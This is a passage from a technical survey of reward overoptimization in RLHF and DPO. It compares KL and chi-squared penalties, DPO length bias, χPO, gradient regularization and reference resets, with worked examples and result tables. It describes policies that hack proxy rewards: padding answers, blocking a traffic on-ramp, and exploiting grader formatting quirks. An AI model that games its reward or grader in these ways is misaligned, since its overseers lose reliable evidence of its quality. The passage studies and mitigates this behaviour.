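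Collecting more labels on ordinary samples helps little. If the bad responses come in 100 equally likely kinds, and each label corrects only the labeled response, Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that 70,000 labels would probably leave the policy giving bad responses more than 70 percent of the time. About 1,540 labels would probably be enough if they covered responses that training against the judge could make common. The paper proposes a way to sample such responses. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labeling them reduced reward hacking, while labeling ordinary samples did not.

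### Overoptimization with light tails

Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the KL penalty weakened, although the favorable theorem seems to imply that quality should keep rising if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

They give an example in which true quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a variance of 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. They say that average quality among the highest-scoring responses approaches 0. The limit is actually 1, because the better of these mediocre responses need smaller errors to reach the same score. Quality still stops improving, even though the error has a light tail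 and averages zero.

Length bias also breaks the independence of error and quality. In the toy model, the responses with the largest errors also had the most harmful padding, so quality fell even though the errors were not heavy-tailed.

A limit on response length makes the catastrophic version less likely. If a model stops with the same probability after every token, response length has a light, exponential tail, and so does a reward proportional to length. A reward proportional to the square of length would have a heavy tail, like exp(−√t), but a token limit cuts it off. At 0.01 points per token, padding a response to a limit of 1,024 tokens adds about 10 points at most. An error confined to a 10-point range can raise the average by at most 10·√(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats allows an increase of at most one point, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example.

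However, a token limit caps the error only if each token adds a modest amount. Responses in the experiment with "the" couldn't exceed 256 tokens, and the reward still passed a billion.

Limiting the reward itself, as with the clipping that *ODIN* tested, is more reliable, but Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent trading stocks with a clipped reward would have no incentive to consider very large gains or losses. The earlier post suggests limiting how much more likely a policy can make any response, which is similar to the quantilization that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. With a limit of 100 times, the million-point response could have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, so it would add at most 0.0001 points to the average.

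### A proxy that correlates with true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that rises steeply with the ratio, whereas a hard limit treats all ratios below it the same. They derive the penalty from a definition of reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with true reward over the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible. For example, a policy trained on the negative of true reward will behave badly, but it would be odd to call that hacking.

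This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the usual one. In the example about why ice floats, only the policy at β = 0.25 counts as reward hacking, because average true quality rose at β = 1. Catastrophic Goodhart wouldn't count if it left quality exactly unchanged.

The proxy can correlate highly with the true reward even if it is wildly wrong about responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation is at least 0.9 when a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a tenth of the variance in true reward. Reward models trained on comparisons give scores with an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so the scores need adjusting before anyone measures the correlation.

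### A lower bound on true reward

The chi-squared divergence is the policy's average probability ratio to the reference policy, minus one:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] − 1, with y drawn from π.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy makes a response 20 times as likely, that response contributes log 20, or about 3, to the KL average and 20 to the chi-squared average. If the policy makes it 20,000 times as likely, the contributions are 9.9 and 20,000.

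Let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(change in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r)·[ (change in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

provided the policy never gives a response that the reference policy could not.

The proof first standardizes both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. It then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from true reward.

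In the ice example, the standard deviations are 0.45 for true quality and 0.6 for proxy reward, and the correlation is 2/3.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proxy reward | +0.36 | +1.10 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.43 | 7.12 |
| Lower bound on the change in true quality | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Actual change in true quality | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The bound guarantees that the policy is an improvement at β = 1 but not at β = 0.25, where quality fell. It is unusually tight here because the example has only three answers.

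To avoid reward hacking, a developer can maximize the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²), so the penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. The bound can show that a policy has improved, but it doesn't detect every improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy has higher proxy and true reward than the reference policy, yet the bound never rises above zero.

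### Chi-squared and KL compared

The two divergences can rank the same changes very differently.

| Change from the reference policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely answers rises to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Million-point response rises from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Normally distributed length shifts by two standard deviations | 2 | 54 |
| Length shifts by four standard deviations | 8 | 8,900,000 |
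| An opening word used 1% of the time becomes universal | 4.6 | 99 |
| A correct answer rises from 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 | 809 |

For a normal distribution shifted by k standard deviations, KL is k²/2 and chi-squared is e^(k²) − 1. For the million-point response, chi-squared is about 0.001²/10⁻¹².

Suppose a developer wants to allow a length shift of two standard deviations. A KL limit of 2 nats permits that shift, but it would also let the policy give the million-point response about 8 percent of the time, which would add about 83,000 points to the average reward. A chi-squared limit of 54 permits the same shift but would allow that response only about 7 times in a million, adding about 7 points.

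Chi-squared works here because the Cauchy-Schwarz limit needs only a finite standard deviation, which many heavy-tailed errors have. In the example, the spurious reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, since 10⁻¹² times a million squared is 1. So a chi-squared divergence of a million can raise the average by at most 1,000, the amount the rare response added.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's probability ratio grows exponentially with reward. If the penalty is β·χ² instead, setting the derivative to zero gives a ratio that grows linearly with reward, with slope 1/(2β), and is zero for low rewards. At β = 0.1, the million-point response would have a probability of five in a million under the χ² penalty, compared with nearly one under KL.

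*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* extends the comparison to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) at order 2 and approaches KL as the order falls to 1. The paper proves that, for some heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence keeps expected reward finite when limiting KL does not. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that used particular tokens to exploit the reward, higher orders inflated proxy reward less than KL did and brought it closer to gold reward.

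Penalizing log(1 + χ²) with a fixed coefficient is less safe than limiting it. A policy that always gives the million-point response would have a log(1 + χ²) of 27.6, the same as its KL divergence, so a coefficient of 0.1 would again deduct only 2.8 points.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also has a weakness, because the developer has to know r and σ_proxy. A developer who estimated them from ordinary samples would almost certainly miss the million-point response. If the proxy were otherwise perfect, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

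### Experiments in five settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a small grid world, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car learns to block an on-ramp so that highway traffic moves faster, while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.

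In settings with many steps, the penalty usually compares the actions that the two policies take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and, in one version, which action it takes there. An insulin policy that gives slightly less than the reference policy at every step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. When a language model writes a single response to a prompt, the two approaches are equivalent.

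The table gives median true reward (higher is better) over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty and the better version of the occupancy measure.

| | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
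| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Outside RLHF, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy generally helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared clearly beat KL only in the grid world and did slightly worse in the pandemic simulator.

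In the RLHF experiments, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had only 70 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. With its best coefficient, chi-squared raised gold reward by 0.57 over the reference policy, compared with 0.44 for KL. The difference is small, but results with chi-squared varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL.

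GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained policies with the supervised model. The median win rate was 52.8 percent with chi-squared and 51.5 percent with KL. All five chi-squared seeds won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons, but the worst KL seed won only 11.9 percent, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

Chi-squared was also easier to tune. Of nine coefficients between 0.00008 and 0.8, five produced a policy that beat the reference policy when used with chi-squared, compared with only two for KL. This matters because developers can't normally choose a coefficient based on true reward.

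The small models and very weak proxy limit the evidence. The researchers also found that a policy could hack the gold reward with enough optimization. In this experiment, they penalized χ² instead of its square root, so the result doesn't directly test the objective in their theorem. Chi-squared preference optimization uses a similar penalty when training directly on comparisons.

### What the stricter penalty costs

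A penalty that grows with the probability ratio discourages every large change, including good ones, and chi-squared especially discourages making rare successes common. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, learning to solve it 90 percent of the time produces a chi-squared divergence of 809. A two-standard-deviation increase in length, which may be mostly padding, produces only 54.

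Chi-squared divergence grows much faster with response length than KL does. If a policy changes each token's distribution independently, KL divergences add across tokens, while the values of 1 + χ² multiply. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 per token corresponds to about 0.05 nats of KL. Over 200 tokens, the totals are roughly 10 nats of KL and a chi-squared divergence of about 190 million.

Chi-squared is also difficult to estimate because a few extreme responses dominate the average. With a length shift of four standard deviations, a typical response is about 3,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, but the average ratio is 8.9 million. Most of that average comes from responses around four standard deviations longer than the trained policy's mean, and only about one response in 30,000 is at least that long. A normal training batch would usually contain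 none, so it would greatly underestimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the penalty in their simulators because training without clipping failed with numerical errors.

The lower bound can be very cautious as well. If proxy and true reward follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and training shifts the policy toward higher proxy reward, true reward rises steadily with the size of the shift. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.48 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats, where the actual gain is 0.96 standard deviations. Beyond about 1.4 nats the bound no longer rules out a loss, so a developer who insisted on the guarantee would have to stop there even though true reward was still rising.

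## Length and overoptimization in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Introduced in 2023, it spread quickly because it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that by early 2024, nine of the ten top models on a public leaderboard of open language models had used DPO. Although there is no separate reward model to hack, DPO policies also learn to write much longer answers, and their quality falls when they move too far from the reference policy.

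### From the optimal policy to a loss

As Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO starts from the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and nobody has to compute Z(x). What remains is

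loss = −log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The DPO loss is the usual reward model loss with the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), in place of the score. Reweighting the reference policy by this implicit reward gives back π, so a DPO policy is always the optimal KL-penalized policy for its own implicit reward. In effect, DPO trains a reward model and fully optimizes against it in a single step, so any error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy.

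The coefficient β still sets how implicit reward converts to probability. Each additional point of implicit reward corresponds to an e^(1/β)-fold increase in a response's odds relative to the reference policy.

DPO never samples from the policy during training or measures its KL divergence from the reference model. If every label for a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widens, so no finite gap minimizes it, whatever the value of β.

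### Twice the length from a small difference in the data

Park and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. DPO policies generated answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. β ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, and answers were longest at 0.05.

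To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted α·|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The same derivation then gives

loss = −log σ( gap in implicit reward + α·(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The length term has a plus sign, even though the aim is to penalize length, because it accounts for part of each preference and so leaves less for the policy to learn. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so the implicit rewards are all zero. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term puts it one point ahead, and the policy gets only a weak push toward it. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the push is 2.7 times as strong. ODIN's length head also absorbs preferences that length can explain, but ODIN learns how much to attribute to length, while here the developer sets α in advance.

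The length term brought answers much closer to the supervised model's length. At the same β, win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias toward longer ones may have hidden some of the benefit.

Ordinary DPO with β = 0.5 produced answers about as long as those from length-regularized runs at lower β, but the regularized policies had higher win rates, by close to 20 percent on the dialogues and 15 percent on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. Unlike a higher β, the length term shortens answers without restricting other changes to the policy.

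Park and colleagues also tracked two training runs on the dialogues over two passes through the data. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of the first pass and reached its highest win rate at that point. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, with less than 40 percent of the KL divergence and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features of the data.

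### Implicit reward and length

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance on the policy's own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from extrapolation, as it does when a separate reward model has to score unfamiliar responses.

Some of this correlation would arise even if the policy had no preference for length. A response's log-probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' ratios, and over the policy's own responses each token adds a positive amount on average, equal to its share of the KL divergence. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher implicit reward. Suppose answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and each token independently adds 0.1 nats on average. If the token ratios vary as they would for a slightly shifted normal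 distribution, length explains 56 percent of the variance in implicit reward. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of length bias than this correlation.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the labels. Its modified method reduced answer length by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance. Another remedy is to divide each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, trained its models this way, mostly with β = 5. For a 100-token answer, that is equivalent to β = 0.05 in ordinary DPO. The paper also describes ordinary DPO as "inherently length-normalized", which seems inconsistent with a loss that sums log-probability ratios over tokens.

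### Win rates rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO overoptimizes in the same way as reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same gap in implicit reward as DPO but compare it with a fixed margin. IPO penalizes any departure from the margin, while SLiC penalizes only gaps smaller than the margin.

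With all three methods, win rates against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d·(α − β·log d), where d is the square root of KL, fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall that depends on √KL, but are not enough to tell which formula is right.

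IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β and overoptimized less, which fits the idea that DPO's loss gives the policy no stopping point. Larger models also did better. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference but that larger reward models delayed overoptimization. The two results are compatible because in DPO the policy is also the reward model.

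*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that this decline is overfitting to the dataset rather than reward overoptimization, since DPO doesn't use a reward model to evaluate newly generated responses. Ordinary overfitting is a less convincing explanation because, with a weak KL constraint, most of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before the policy had seen any comparison twice.

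Length explained more of the variance in implicit reward for the smallest model, and more at small KL divergences than at large ones. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on simple features such as length. Summing over tokens can't explain the KL result, because its effect grows with KL. In the example above, reducing the average from 0.1 to 0.01 nats per token would cut the share of variance explained by length from 56 to 11 percent. Summing over tokens may explain part of the difference between model sizes, since the smallest model had the largest divergences.

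Adding Park and colleagues' length term to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs changed the win rate at each KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The regularized policies had higher win rates after correction for length. Without that correction, they did worse than ordinary DPO, apparently where the KL constraint was weak. In the toy model, by contrast, removing length from the reward helped most at large divergences. The results probably differ because length was the toy reward's only error, while a real policy can exploit several.

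*ConfPO* (2025) reports less overoptimization when a method similar to DPO trains on fewer than half of the tokens, chosen by the policy's confidence in them. Choosing tokens at random did not improve learning. The paper suggests that skipping unimportant tokens avoids increasing KL divergence through changes that don't matter.

### Choosing β without a reliable signal

A DPO developer can't easily tell from the training statistics when the win rate has peaked. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

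Newer models have the same problem. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying β and the learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, enough for the best policy to win 84.5 percent of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the supervised model by 176 points, but the worst settings produced policies that scored below it.

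Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss worked badly. On a scale from 0 for the best available settings to 1 for the worst, the chosen settings averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, this method selected the worst settings available. Checkpoints from 20 to 30 percent of the way through training were more useful for ranking settings. Two judge models gave similar rankings for all but the smallest model, although both could still be biased toward length.

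### Responses the data never mention

Rafailov and colleagues trace overoptimization to responses that never appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first and second answers, with opposite labels. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does so too. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent is optimal, but so is one that gives them 1 percent each and the third answer 98 percent, because the third answer appears in no comparison.

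One experiment tested whether training moves probability toward unseen answers, using a small recurrent network trained on a single comparison between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both of these sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison.

Preferred answers often become less likely in real DPO training as well. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this is partly expected, because the reference policy has usually learned to imitate those answers, so moving away from it tends to lower their probability. Win rates rose at first as this happened and fell only later. The decline therefore does not prove harm, but it also does not show which other answers become more likely.

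Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep the new policy where the data are informative. They measure coverage by C, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's responses. This equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. If the implicit reward has a typical error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as about ε·√C.

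A penalty of β·C is enough to offset that error, because ε·√C − β·C never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit. For example, if a policy shifts a normally distributed feature by three standard deviations, its coverage is about 8,100. With ε and β both equal to 0.1, the error could be as large as 9 points, but the KL penalty deducts only 0.45, while a penalty of β·C would deduct 810.

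### Adding a chi-squared term

Huang, Zhan and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), makes a small change to DPO. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Where DPO uses log z, χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z.

The z + log z term in χPO comes from penalizing the sum of chi-squared and KL divergence. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the derivative of this penalty, up to a constant that cancels as before. The chi-squared part, ½(z − 1)², contributes z to the derivative, and the KL part contributes log z. The KL part is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds. χPO also clips the gap in implicit reward to a fixed range.

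The extra z makes large increases in probability unnecessary. To give one response a one-point lead over another whose probability hasn't changed, DPO with β = 0.1 has to make it 22,000 times as likely, while χPO with the same β has to make it only about nine times as likely. For responses that have become much less likely, z is close to zero and the two methods behave almost identically.

An example from the paper shows what this can prevent. The table uses 100 comparisons and β = 0.1. Two answers are so rare that there is about a 13 percent chance that neither appears in the comparisons. If neither appears, the data can't show which is good, and the learned reward may favor the wrong one.

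| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy, while χPO comes close to always giving the acceptable answer. Raising β to about 0.2 would bring DPO's average to 0.42, so much of its failure here comes from the choice of β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that DPO still does worse than χPO even at its best setting, and that its reward approaches the acceptable answer's exponentially more slowly as data increase.

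### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy that has coverage C. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√( C / n ).

Four times as much data halves the possible shortfall, and matching a policy with 100 times the coverage coefficient takes 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coverage coefficient among all the policies that training could produce, even if the target policy stays close to the data.

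The theorem assumes that some policy the model can represent is optimal under the combined penalty, and that the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. The constant in front of the square root grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match, but this coverage is unknown in practice. For long answers, C can also be so large (about 190 million in the earlier 200-token example) that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a realistic dataset.

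The theorem also defines true reward by annotators' preferences, so it covers errors from having too few comparisons but not a preference for length that the annotators share. If they consistently overvalue long answers, χPO with unlimited data will learn to do so too. The theorem also requires the preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

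Barla and colleagues object to another assumption, that both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy. Developers often use answers from other models. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't access.

Their alternative, PEPO, splits the comparisons into parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it and rescales the results, so a response that only one policy favors stays rare. Generating an answer takes longer when the policies disagree. The proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses, but PEPO improved on DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or altered to protect privacy.

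### Tests of chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
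| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO did about equally well. χPO did better when training ran longer or β was too small. At β = 0.005, DPO lost almost every comparison after four passes, while χPO still won about half. But χPO did not eliminate overoptimization, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell to 48 percent after four passes.

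The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies had much lower KL divergences. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is more robust to poorly chosen settings, but not that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used a chi-squared penalty in reinforcement learning, also with a small model.

### Other divergences

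KL and chi-squared both belong to a family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E[ f( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π_ref,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives the usual KL divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyze the whole family in online training, where the developer collects a new comparison in each round. They show that for suitable choices of f, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T.

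The choice of f affects how strongly errors in the reward change the policy. The table gives the proportional change in a response's probability for a small error in its reward, with the KL penalty set to 1. The values leave out the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to 1.

| Penalty | Response ten times rarer | Unchanged | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
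| Forward KL | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. This penalty makes the trained policy most sensitive to errors on the responses it has made more likely, which is where reward hacking occurs. The combined chi-squared penalty makes the policy least sensitive to errors on those responses.

Wu and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall depends on the largest such value over all responses. For the combined penalty, this maximum is always below 1, so the bound is tighter than for KL. But the maximum is close to 1 if the policy has made any response very rare, so the improvement may be slight.

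In simulations with ten possible actions and no language model, the combined penalty also led to smaller shortfalls than KL. But Wu and colleagues measured each shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty, and a stronger penalty makes that policy easier to match. A smaller shortfall therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher true reward.

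## Training with other regularizers or with no KL penalty

A limit on the policy's distance from the reference policy applies whether or not the reward model still scores the policy's responses accurately. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead try to steer training toward responses that the reward model scores accurately, however far they are from the reference policy.

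### Flat and sharp peaks

The average reward depends on the policy's weights, and training moves them toward a peak in reward. Near a sharp peak, a tiny change to the weights lowers the reward a lot, while near a flat peak it makes little difference. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks are often errors in the grader. For example, the grader might give full marks to a wrong answer because of one particular arrangement of formatting tags.

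Their argument starts from the known tendency of a penalty on steepness to lead training to flatter peaks. At a flat peak, they show, the policy rarely writes two nearly identical responses that receive very different scores. Such a pair would be a sign of error, because true quality should barely differ between nearly identical responses. Suppose it differs by at most a, but the reward model scores some of these pairs more than K points apart, with K larger than a. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

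2·( σ(K) − σ(a) )²·P,

where P is the probability of drawing such a pair. With K = 2, a = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.013.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a normal distribution, which isn't true of text. It also requires a measure of distance between responses under which true quality changes gradually. Counting changed words doesn't work, because replacing "Paris" with "London" can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they acknowledge that this may also fail in math, where only one answer is correct.

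They also warn that the method could favor regions where the reward model is wrong but flat. Length bias can be a similarly smooth error. If each extra token adds 0.01 points, nearly identical responses always get nearly identical scores, so the theory gives no reason to expect that penalizing steepness would prevent padding.

### Computing the gradient penalty

The gradient is the direction in which the average reward J rises fastest, and its length, or norm, is how steeply J rises. Gradient regularization maximizes

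J − γ·‖gradient of J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the effect of the second term exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients. Treating the reward with its sign reversed as a loss, each update has three steps:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient of the loss, g₁.
2. Move the weights slightly along g₁, by ε·g₁, which makes the policy a little worse. Compute a second gradient, g₂, from the same responses.
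3. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If the two gradients are the same, the penalty has no effect. The more the gradient changes over the small step, the more the penalty alters the update. In the math experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduced to g₂ (apart from some clipping), and each update was the one calculated for a slightly worse policy.

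The second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The method also doesn't need a reference model in memory.

### Resetting the reference policy

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset the reference every 200 steps. Earlier work on reasoning models had used resets because the KL penalty eventually grew large enough to overwhelm the reward.

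In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·exp( k·r(x, y)/β ),

the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one run at β = 0.06.

In a summarization experiment with these two coefficients, the proxy rewards were similar at the point where they should match in theory, but gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference improved on a constant β but did not match resets. Resets also gave higher gold reward than any constant β at the same KL divergence. This limits how far Gao and colleagues' early-stopping finding generalizes, because gold reward here depended on the training method as well as the KL divergence.

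Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm spiked. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. Each new round therefore began with a more accurate reward model. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one training run.

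The next table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, as judged by the gold reward model.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and made no real difference to the fourth. They also need many more training steps.

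### Replacing the KL penalty

For a broader test, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the policies' answers against reference answers.

| Win rate | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
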